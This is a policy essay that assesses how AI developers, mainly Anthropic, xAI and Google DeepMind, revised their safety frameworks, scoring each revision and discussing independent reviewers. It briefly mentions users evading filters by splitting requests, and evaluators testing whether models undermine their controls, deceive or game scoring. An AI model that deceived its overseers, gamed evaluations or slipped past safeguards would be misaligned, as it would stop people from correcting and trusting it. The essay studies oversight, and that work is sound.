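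A reason written afterwards can be useful if it is specific, because it has consequences that outsiders can check. If Alder says that an old flaw in the test network inflated its model's scores, it should also re-examine every other threshold it measures on that network. Outsiders would notice if it corrected only the one that was blocking a release. If Alder says only that it is "refining its approach", outsiders have nothing to check, so the statement deserves little credit.

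Plausible reasons are also easy to write, so a cynical company may publish them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of honest companies and 60% of cynical ones would publish a full changelog with reasons. An honest company would then be 1.5 times as likely as a cynical one to publish, while a cynical company would be four times as likely as an honest one not to. Failing the test therefore counts against a developer more than passing it counts in its favour. Failure is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because haste, cautious lawyers or carelessness can also cause it.

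### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some reasons would help attackers. If Alder changes its filters because people have learned to get past them by splitting up their requests, a full explanation would teach others the method. Alder could instead disclose that it has changed the filters, say whether the new requirement is stricter or looser, and explain that it is withholding the rest for security reasons.

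In California, a developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU code lets developers keep sensitive details from the public but not from the AI Office. Both are better than silence because someone outside the company could eventually compare the public reason with the private one.

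Security concerns do not explain much of what xAI and Google DeepMind left out. xAI would not have helped an attacker by explaining why it had dropped external testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind had already published the names of its councils and its more detailed thresholds in version 2.0, and it still links to that document. The councils may well still meet as before, and the company may simply have wanted a text that would still be accurate after its next reorganisation. But outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who has to approve a dangerous model, and Google DeepMind did not tell them why.

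### Marks for the two revisions

The marks for Google DeepMind apply to the change from version 2.0 to version 3.0.

| Test | xAI, August 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Not met: Stelling and colleagues found no rationale with the changes | Not met: it referred to evolving research in general, but tied no finding to the looser text |
| Published reasons | Not met: the changes came without a changelog or clear justification | Partly met: it announced its additions and linked to the old versions, but the framework lists no changes and the looser text has no clear justification |
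| Independent review | Cannot be told: no review is on record, but xAI could have commissioned one privately | Cannot be told: it mentioned working with outside experts, but not whether they examined these changes |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Cannot be told: one revision of a draft cannot show a pattern | Cannot be told: versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain changes in both directions, but there have been only three revisions |
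| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: xAI offered no case for the looser wording, let alone a stronger one | Not met: every update goes through the same review, and it offered no stronger case for the looser text |

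## Did anyone independent review the change?

An independent reviewer can see material that a developer will never publish, such as internal test results or the memo that first proposed a change. But outsiders often do not know whether a review took place, so all four revisions marked so far got "cannot be told" for independent review.

### Three kinds of outside review

"External review" can mean three kinds of work. Suppose Alder wants to raise its threshold from 10 to 30.

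- In a revision review, the reviewer reads the old text, the proposed text and Alder's reasons, and judges whether the reasons justify the change.
- In an evidence review, the reviewer checks the facts behind Alder's view of the risk, for example by running its model against well-maintained networks.
- In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Alder followed the text in force, for example whether it kept a model that scored 12 out of use until the filters were ready.

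Only a revision review tests the change directly. An evidence reviewer might confirm that the test network was flawed and still have no view on whether the new number should be 30 or 15, or on why Alder changed "will" to "may" in the same week. A compliance auditor checks only whether the company followed the current text, so a company that lowered its standards every year and met them all would pass every audit.

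Evidence reviews can still support a revision, especially if the outsider reported the flaw in the network before Alder's model scored 22. A compliance audit can rule out one bad motive, which is loosening a rule because the company is already breaking it. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic was already breaking its insider rule when it loosened that rule in May 2025. An audit showing that the company had met the old standard until the day it changed would have answered him.

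A developer meets the test if an independent reviewer examined the proposed text before it took effect. It partly meets the test if the review came afterwards, or if outsiders checked only the evidence for that particular change. A compliance audit alone is not enough.

### What makes a reviewer independent

If Alder picks the reviewer, pays it and decides whether to hire it again next year, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have relatives, partners or housemates there, and the same goes for their superiors. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them, so a firm that earns half its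 income from AI companies could still be allowed.

A reviewer also needs to see the company's earlier drafts, the options it rejected, and the test results it had when it decided. For reviewing a revision, these documents matter more than access to models, which is what most AI assessments need. They are also the documents most likely to show whether a launch date influenced the decision.

Freedom to publish varies widely, even between one organisation's reviews of the same developer. METR reviewed Anthropic several times in late 2026. METR (2026) summarised its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, done under an unpaid agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's *Independent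 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR has also placed a team of six inside Anthropic, on terms that Syzov (2026) quotes from the company in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
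|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it, though METR signed off on the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section | The internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part, though it did neither |
| Assessment of AI research | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information |
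| Embedded team | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, with no veto |

In the assessment of AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but must take much of the support for it on trust. This limits the review's value, though the review is far more useful than it would be if METR had to hide the gaps.

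Finally, it matters whether the developer must respond to the review, because a company can publish a damning review and carry on as before. If Alder had to reply in writing before its new threshold took effect, it would have to commit to a reason that others could check. Anthropic asks reviewers to explain where they disagree with its Risk Reports, but its policy does not require the company to respond.

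### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company's board can see confidential documents and refuse a change, which gives it more power than any outside reviewer. But directors are responsible for the company's success, and at Anthropic they make the decision that a review is supposed to check. A committee of directors can be somewhat more independent of management. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Because the committee is still part of the board, its approval is stronger evidence of good faith than an executive's but weaker than an outsider's.

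The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent than Anthropic's board because it sits outside the board. Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

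The Trust has less power over the framework itself. The board only has to consult the Trust about changes, and the policy neither lets the Trust block them nor requires it to publish its advice. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer Anthropic has chosen for a Risk Report, but it cannot use the policy to stop the board from deleting the rule that requires a review. Outsiders who read that the board consulted the Trust cannot tell from that what the Trust advised.

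### Anthropic's rules and the reviews so far

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, requires an external review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which means, roughly, that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Second, the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition is met. In other cases Anthropic can choose whether to hold a review, unless the Trust requests one, and a review at the Trust's request may be private.

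The terms of a mandatory review are good. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they assess whether the public redactions are justified. They must keep secrets such as a model's design, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The timing is less good, because Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic writes that it will try to move the review earlier.

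None of this requires an outsider to review a change to the framework. Reviewers see changes only indirectly, through a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the policy since the previous report. That section covers new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In a full review, at least one outsider would read it, but the new rules would already be in force. Anthropic also promises a third-party compliance audit about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

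In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that rapid progress would not cross the threshold for automated AI research if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company gave a coherent reason: it wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, and a steady pace suggests that none has begun. But the same threshold helps determine when outside review becomes mandatory, so Anthropic could narrow the conditions that require it without asking a reviewer.

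Outsiders have already published disagreements with Anthropic about its risk evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". In its original review, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It later published an updated version with an account of the differences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

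These are evidence reviews, and they could help readers judge a later revision. If Anthropic raised its early-warning threshold next year, readers would know that an outsider had already questioned which side of the old threshold its models were on. They could then ask whether the company had addressed that doubt or had raised the threshold to avoid it.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators may eventually become more involved with the framework. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access and named two other evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that the role was partly to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". The stated role covers compliance with existing promises and does not include approving new rules or seeing them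 in advance, though a team with access to internal tools might notice a proposed revision and comment on it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The company announced pilots with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of most of the work.

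- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A further test of the company's monitoring systems is planned.
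- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The four projects' announced subjects are models and safeguards, not changes to the Preparedness Framework. Their findings could still be evidence for or against a future change. If OpenAI dropped a safeguard on the grounds that its monitors had become reliable, METR's findings about those monitors would help test that claim.

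Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will report its requests and any that OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members have authority over the company, will receive the complete findings, including those withheld from the public.

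Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

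Such limits may be tolerable in a test of whether a model deceives its users, since testers can examine the model. They would do more harm in a review of a changed safety commitment. An engineer who knows that managers moved a threshold to meet a launch date is unlikely to say so in a conversation that the company must be told about in advance.

### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

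Under that wording, auditors might check compliance, test models or look at how companies change their rules. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a company can satisfy the pledge without showing an auditor any revision to its framework. An auditor with a broader mandate could help a great deal, especially at companies that have published little about outside review.

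### What developers had promised in 2025

SaferAI's comparison scored companies on external audits. G42 got 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while several others got 10%. The scores show that some developers had committed to far more outside scrutiny than others.

The scores rate texts from 2025, before the Trust's new powers, the embedded teams and the accord. They measure what companies wrote about audits in general, so a high score doesn't show that anyone reviewed a revision. G42's 90% would have been more convincing from a scorer other than SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework.

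### Can a reviewer who needs access be independent?

Gyges answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR says some of its own staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face stricter rules about such relationships when they audit a company. Anthropic bans reviewers who have relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but this would not exclude someone with close friends there.

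METR's record partly answers the concern that a reviewer who depends on a developer for access will not criticize it. METR depended on Anthropic for access and still published its disagreement in May and its doubts about the early-warning threshold in November. A captured reviewer would probably have published neither, although outsiders cannot know what a less dependent one would have added. It also helps when reviewers can disclose their terms. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly, so readers can discount its conclusions where OpenAI restricted it. Companies also have a reason not to drop their evaluators after a critical report, because doing so would attract more attention than the report had.

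These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a reviewer may soften a judgment to keep access without anyone noticing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. Regular reports would make it harder for a company to publish only the convenient ones. But longer relationships give reviewers more to lose, so a legal right of access would protect them better than a contract the developer can end.

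Another objection is that too few people are qualified to do these reviews. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing Risk Reports. Gyges considers METR's staff far too small for its task at Anthropic alone. If every developer needed METR's approval for each edit, the reviews would become superficial or good-faith corrections would be delayed for months.

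Reviewers are less scarce for revisions than for tests of whether a model is hiding its intentions. A network security firm could judge whether Alder's test network was out of date. Specialists in biological weapons could do the same for a threshold in their field, and a careful lawyer would notice that "will" had become "may". Developers could also reserve independent review for changes that loosen an important commitment and skip it for minor edits such as spelling corrections.

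Publishing the proposed text in advance would widen the pool of reviewers further, since critics such as Greenblatt and Zhu could comment without a contract and have no access that the developer could withdraw. They could not check Alder's confidential trial results, so Alder would still need a reviewer who can see them. Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, and a developer could give outside critics and reviewers with access the same 30 days before it loosened a rule.

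## Does the developer tighten its rules as readily as it loosens them?

Some evidence about a developer's motive appears only over several revisions. A developer passes this test if what it learns leads it to tighten its rules as well as loosen them.

### Why honest corrections should go both ways

Suppose Alder wrote 20 rules before it had much data, and its guesses were too strict as often as they were too lax. As it learned more, it would correct both kinds of mistake, so about half of its corrections would tighten a rule. The chance that its first eight corrections would all loosen one is 1 in 256. A company that looks for mistakes only in the rules that get in its way would easily produce such a record.

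Anthropic has acknowledged that its early rules could be too lax or too strict. When it dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it explained that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

But the argument fails if the first draft was too strict overall, and developers sometimes make it strict on purpose. Anthropic's first framework called for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. If 80% of Alder's rules were too strict, an honest Alder would loosen eight times in a row about 17% of the time. A cynical company that loosens 95% of the time would do so about 66% of the time. The cynical company would then be only about four times as likely as the honest one to produce this record, compared with 170 times if the errors had been balanced. Even these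 figures overstate the evidence, because one decision can produce several changes, so eight edits in one revision are not independent.

A record of mostly loosening therefore suggests bad faith but doesn't prove it, and how strongly it suggests this depends on how cautious the first draft was. The best evidence of that caution is what the developer wrote at the time. If Alder said in its first framework that it had set the threshold at half the level it feared, readers should expect some honest loosening later. The claim that the old rules were overcautious deserves less credit if Alder first makes it in the revision that loosens them. Even a cautious first draft will miss some dangers, so an honest developer should add rules as it discovers those dangers. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

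### How to keep a tally

1. Split each revision into separate changes, and include additions. Zhu's 75% share of weakened or removed commitments falls to 48% once the 173 new commitments count as changes too.
2. Code the direction of each change. Does the new text allow something the old text forbade, or forbid something it allowed? If it does both, the change is mixed and its direction is open to dispute.
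3. Weight each change by importance. A simple scale gives 10 points to a change that can affect whether the developer trains or releases a model, or which safeguards the model needs. It gives 3 points to a change in what people outside senior management can learn or do, and 1 point to other procedures.
4. Record whether the rule was about to bind, meaning that a model or a deadline would soon have triggered it. Tightening a rule costs little when no model is near it.

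The points are rough judgments, so whoever keeps the tally should fix the scale before scoring any changes. It also helps to count the disputed changes both ways and check whether the result stays the same.

Suppose Alder makes six changes at once. It will review its framework twice a year instead of once, keep test records for five years instead of three, name an officer to answer questions, train new staff on the framework, and number the framework's versions. It will also raise its threshold from 10 to 30. Alder could truthfully announce that five of its six changes make the framework stricter. But on the scale above, the five tightenings earn 5 points and the loosening earns 10. The old threshold was also the only one of these rules that would have held back the model that just scored 22.

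### Anthropic's versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its pause commitment. By July, it had revised the new text four times. The table classifies the main changes, based on the changelog and a comparison of version 3.4 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Change | Version | Direction | Points | Was the rule about to bind? |
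|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold gets a new baseline | 3.1 | Disputable | 10 | Not yet, but models were getting closer |
| Risk Reports compare internal models with those in earlier reports, not with public models | 3.1 | Disputable | 3 | Unclear |
| Anthropic states that it may pause even when no rule requires it | 3.1 | Neither | 0 | No |
| The Trust can request reviews, must approve reviewers and receives briefings | 3.2 | Tighter (three changes) | 9 | No |
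| Threshold for novel weapons gets a new definition | 3.3 | Disputable | 10 | Unclear |
| Fewer new models need a risk analysis between reports | 3.3 | Looser | 3 | Yes |
| Reports can leave out internal models that raise only weapons risks | By 3.4 | Looser | 3 | Unclear |
| AI research threshold becomes harder to cross | 3.4 | Looser | 10 | Not yet, but models were getting closer |
| Reports can describe a date up to 30 days before publication | 3.4 | Looser | 3 | Yes |
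| At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | 3.4 | Looser | 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic must disclose each redaction | 3.4 | Tighter | 3 | No |
| Several outside reviewers can divide a report between them | 3.4 | Disputable | 3 | No |

Among the changes with a clear direction, four tighten the framework and five loosen it, but the loosening changes total 22 points and the tightening changes 12. The result depends on the disputable changes, which total another 26 points. Tightening leads 38 to 22 if they are all read in Anthropic's favour, and loosening leads 48 to 12 if they are all read against it.

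### The AI research threshold

In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had meant overall progress. Doubling productivity is easier, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. The clarification therefore loosened the rule for anyone who had thought it referred to productivity.

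Version 3.1 also removed the fixed period. It compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to the research. Nobody can observe that hypothetical pace, so outsiders have less to check than before. Google DeepMind made a similar change when it replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates". Anthropic's new baseline is stricter if progress without AI's help would now be slower than in 2018–2024, and looser if it would be faster.

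Version 3.4 is easier to classify. To count, progress must now be double the pace expected without AI's help and also double the fastest pace that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose a measure of AI ability once rose by 10 points a year, would now rise by 4 without AI's help, and rises by 9 with it. That pace counts under version 3.1 because 9 is more than double 4, but under version 3.4 it would have to reach 20. Anthropic also now requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, rather than that it "could lead" to it.

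Anthropic argues that a steady pace is no sign of runaway acceleration. This assumes that whatever is slowing progress will continue to slow it. In the example, AI already accounts for more than half of the yearly gain. If a chip shortage were slowing progress and then ended, progress could jump before Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed.

The change gets 10 points because other rules depend on this threshold. The threshold helps trigger outside review, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development cover only models that cross it. Those promises apply if the company is clearly in the lead or if its competitors all have strong safeguards.

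Anthropic's models were approaching the threshold during these months. In April, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations, had not crossed it, but "with less confidence than for any prior model" (quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*). An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. However, Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic was probably not about to reach the threshold in July, but it was closer to it than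 in February.

### The weapons threshold

Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old definition, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a team such as a moderately funded group with expert support. The weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one. The weapon now only needs to be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19.

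Whether the new threshold is tighter than the old one depends on the model. A model that halves a team's work but can't replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Only the new threshold would be crossed by a model that can replace the specialist in work on a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. The new text also measures a model's help against a baseline world with no AI better than that of 2023. This is useful because each generation of models would otherwise make the next one's contribution look small.

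Anthropic explained the change only by saying that the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern". It did not say which kind of AI model it meant. It had rated the risk in this category for Mythos Preview as low "with substantial uncertainty", so the definition may have mattered soon. Anthropic could have settled most of the doubt by saying whether the new definition changed how any existing model was classified.

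### Risk analyses between reports

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion of the risks whenever it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company probably broke this promise. Anthropic published the discussion on April 7, but some partners had been using Mythos for weeks by then. The delay was a breach only if their access counted as public deployment, a term the framework did not define. The post describes the lapse as minor in itself, but as a worrying sign that Anthropic might be unable to follow a checklist.

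Anthropic revised the rule seven weeks later, in version 3.3. It now has to publish a new analysis only if a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed in any public document. This sensibly avoids repetition, since the company also analyses risks in the documents it publishes with its models. Version 3.3 also clarifies that the test for internal models is whether the risk is significantly higher than before, even if it is still low.

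The post had pointed out two other gaps, both of which favour Anthropic. The framework did not define public deployment, and it set no deadline for deciding whether an internal model needs an analysis. Version 3.4 still has both gaps. A developer that tightens its rules as readily as it loosens them would probably have closed these gaps while rewriting the same clause, particularly after the post had described them publicly.

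### Coverage and redactions

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's changes to coverage five weeks earlier had allowed a gap of up to 30 days between the coverage date and publication, and it used all 30. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5, so the report did not have to include that model. Mowshowitz thought a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now "quite a while".

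Anthropic gave a specific reason for showing the complete report to fewer employees: some information is both important to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. Other staff still receive a lightly redacted version. The change weakens a check, because the framework relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. That check can still work with 200 readers, provided management does not choose only sympathetic ones.

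The new duty to disclose redactions does tighten the rules, and it prevents Anthropic from becoming more secretive later. But it required no change in July, and Anthropic said its previous report already met the standard. The Trust's new powers are more substantial because they let someone other than management start a review.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. These goals are not binding, but the framework says the company will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must disclose changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. It also keeps old Roadmaps online, so outsiders can check whether it has weakened its goals.

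In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. Removing a goal after meeting it is not a loosening, and adding more detailed ones is a mild tightening, but launching a project is a modest target. The next revision will be more informative if Anthropic has missed a goal by then and has to decide whether to keep it.

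### The measures of November 30, 2026

The best test of the symmetry argument is how a developer responds to evidence that a danger is greater than expected. Anthropic reported such evidence in August, when it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractor conversations for eleven months.

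Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced stricter practices on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company as adopting this wait "as an experiment". Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company could extend the delay and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

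News reports differ on whether Anthropic also paused releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. A training delay alone does not stop the company from releasing models it has already trained.

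In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid advances, full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later. The six-week training delay would push it back only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. These estimates leave out any benefit from six weeks of security work, which was the stated purpose of the training delay.

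Häggström found the two-week wait hopelessly short. Amodei himself proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Häggström objected that Anthropic would not adopt that period unless its competitors did too. Two weeks is still more than Anthropic's framework had required.

The measures restrict what Anthropic does, but they don't yet count as tightening its rules. Amodei called them steps "we hope to formalize over time", so they were not yet part of the framework when he announced them. A chief executive's essay does not go through the framework's approval process or its changelog, and Anthropic could end the experiment without revising the framework. The 14-day wait would earn 10 points on the scale if a new version of the framework required it, but until then it belongs in a separate column for practice.

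The motive for the delay is also hard to judge. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it, and the announcement followed protests and public criticism from safety researchers. A tightening made to calm critics can still reduce risk, but it is little evidence of whether a company will tighten its rules as readily as it loosens them when the evidence changes. The transfer of staff is more persuasive than the announcement alone because it takes people away from building models.

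### Marks for versions 3.1 to 3.4

The marks cover the four revisions of the framework and leave out the November measures.

| Test | Versions 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Not met: Anthropic cited points raised in discussion and its own growth, but no finding that the old thresholds had misjudged the risk |
| Published reasons | Partly met: it logged each revision and explained several changes well, but gave one phrase for the weapons threshold and no specific reason for changing which internal models its reports cover |
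| Independent review | Cannot be told: its rules required consultation with the Trust, but it published no review of the proposed texts |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Partly met: it strengthened the Trust's role and disclosure of redactions, but the one threshold change with a clear direction was a loosening |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: every change needed the same approval, and the longer explanation for the AI research threshold came without data |

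## Should loosening a rule need more proof than tightening it?

A developer passes this test if it demands a stronger case for loosening a rule than for tightening one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind put looser rules through the same approval process as stricter ones. Magic made loosening harder by requiring board approval and outside advice before it could raise its threshold. The test is fair only if there is good reason to treat loosening and tightening differently.

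### The case for a higher burden

Keeping a rule too strict is often easier to undo than making it too loose. If Alder keeps its threshold at 10 when 30 would have been safe, it loses some sales and its customers wait for a useful model, but it can correct the mistake next month. If it raises the threshold to 30 when 10 was right, a criminal might use the model to shut down a hospital's network, and no later revision would undo the harm. Some loosenings are less dangerous because Alder can reverse them. It can put the filters back on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that a thief has copied.

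Alder also profits from the mistake of setting the threshold too high, because it can sell a model sooner while most of the harm falls on strangers. Its executives are therefore more likely to notice arguments for loosening and to find them convincing, even if nobody is lying. Requiring more proof for loosening helps offset that bias.

Other people may also have relied on the old rule. Williams and Freund write that such frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. An engineer might have joined Alder, or a legislator might have settled for a weaker law, because Alder had promised to delay dangerous models. Tightening the rule rarely lets these people down, but loosening it does, even if the new rule suits the risk better.

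Developers can answer that they always reserved the right to revise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, has also said he saw few specific examples of people making important plans because of the company's promises. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Readers should take a right to revise as notice that the text may change, but not as notice that the company may change it for any reason.

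### A worked example

Loosening a rule needs more proof when a wrong loosening would do more harm than keeping a rule that is too strict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong loosening would do 90 units of harm and keeping a rule that is too strict would do 10. Alder isn't sure whether its threshold is too strict. The expected harm of each choice is the harm from a mistake multiplied by the chance of making that mistake.

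| Chance that the old rule is too strict | Expected cost of loosening it | Expected cost of keeping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 5 | Keep |
| 80% | 18 | 8 | Keep |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | Loosen |

Alder should therefore loosen the rule only if it is more than 90% confident that the rule is too strict. The break-even confidence level is the loss from wrongly loosening the rule divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly keeping it, which here is 90 ÷ (90 + 10).

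With the same costs, tightening needs much less proof than loosening. If there is a 15% chance that the threshold is too lax, the expected cost is 13.5 for leaving it alone and 8.5 for tightening it. Alder should tighten whenever that chance exceeds 10%.

Alder's own break-even point would be about 47% if it bore only a tenth of the harm from a wrong loosening, or 9 units, but the full 10 units from keeping a needlessly strict rule. An executive who considered only the company's interests would therefore loosen the rule on far too little evidence. The proper break-even point is higher when people rely on the rule, rising from 90% to 92% if breaking a promise does 2 units of harm even when the new rule is better.

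But the bar depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For a minor change to a testing schedule, a mistake in either direction might do about equal harm, so 50% would be enough. A strict rule can also be dangerous. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If keeping a strict rule could do 90 units of harm in this way, the bar for loosening it would again fall to 50%.

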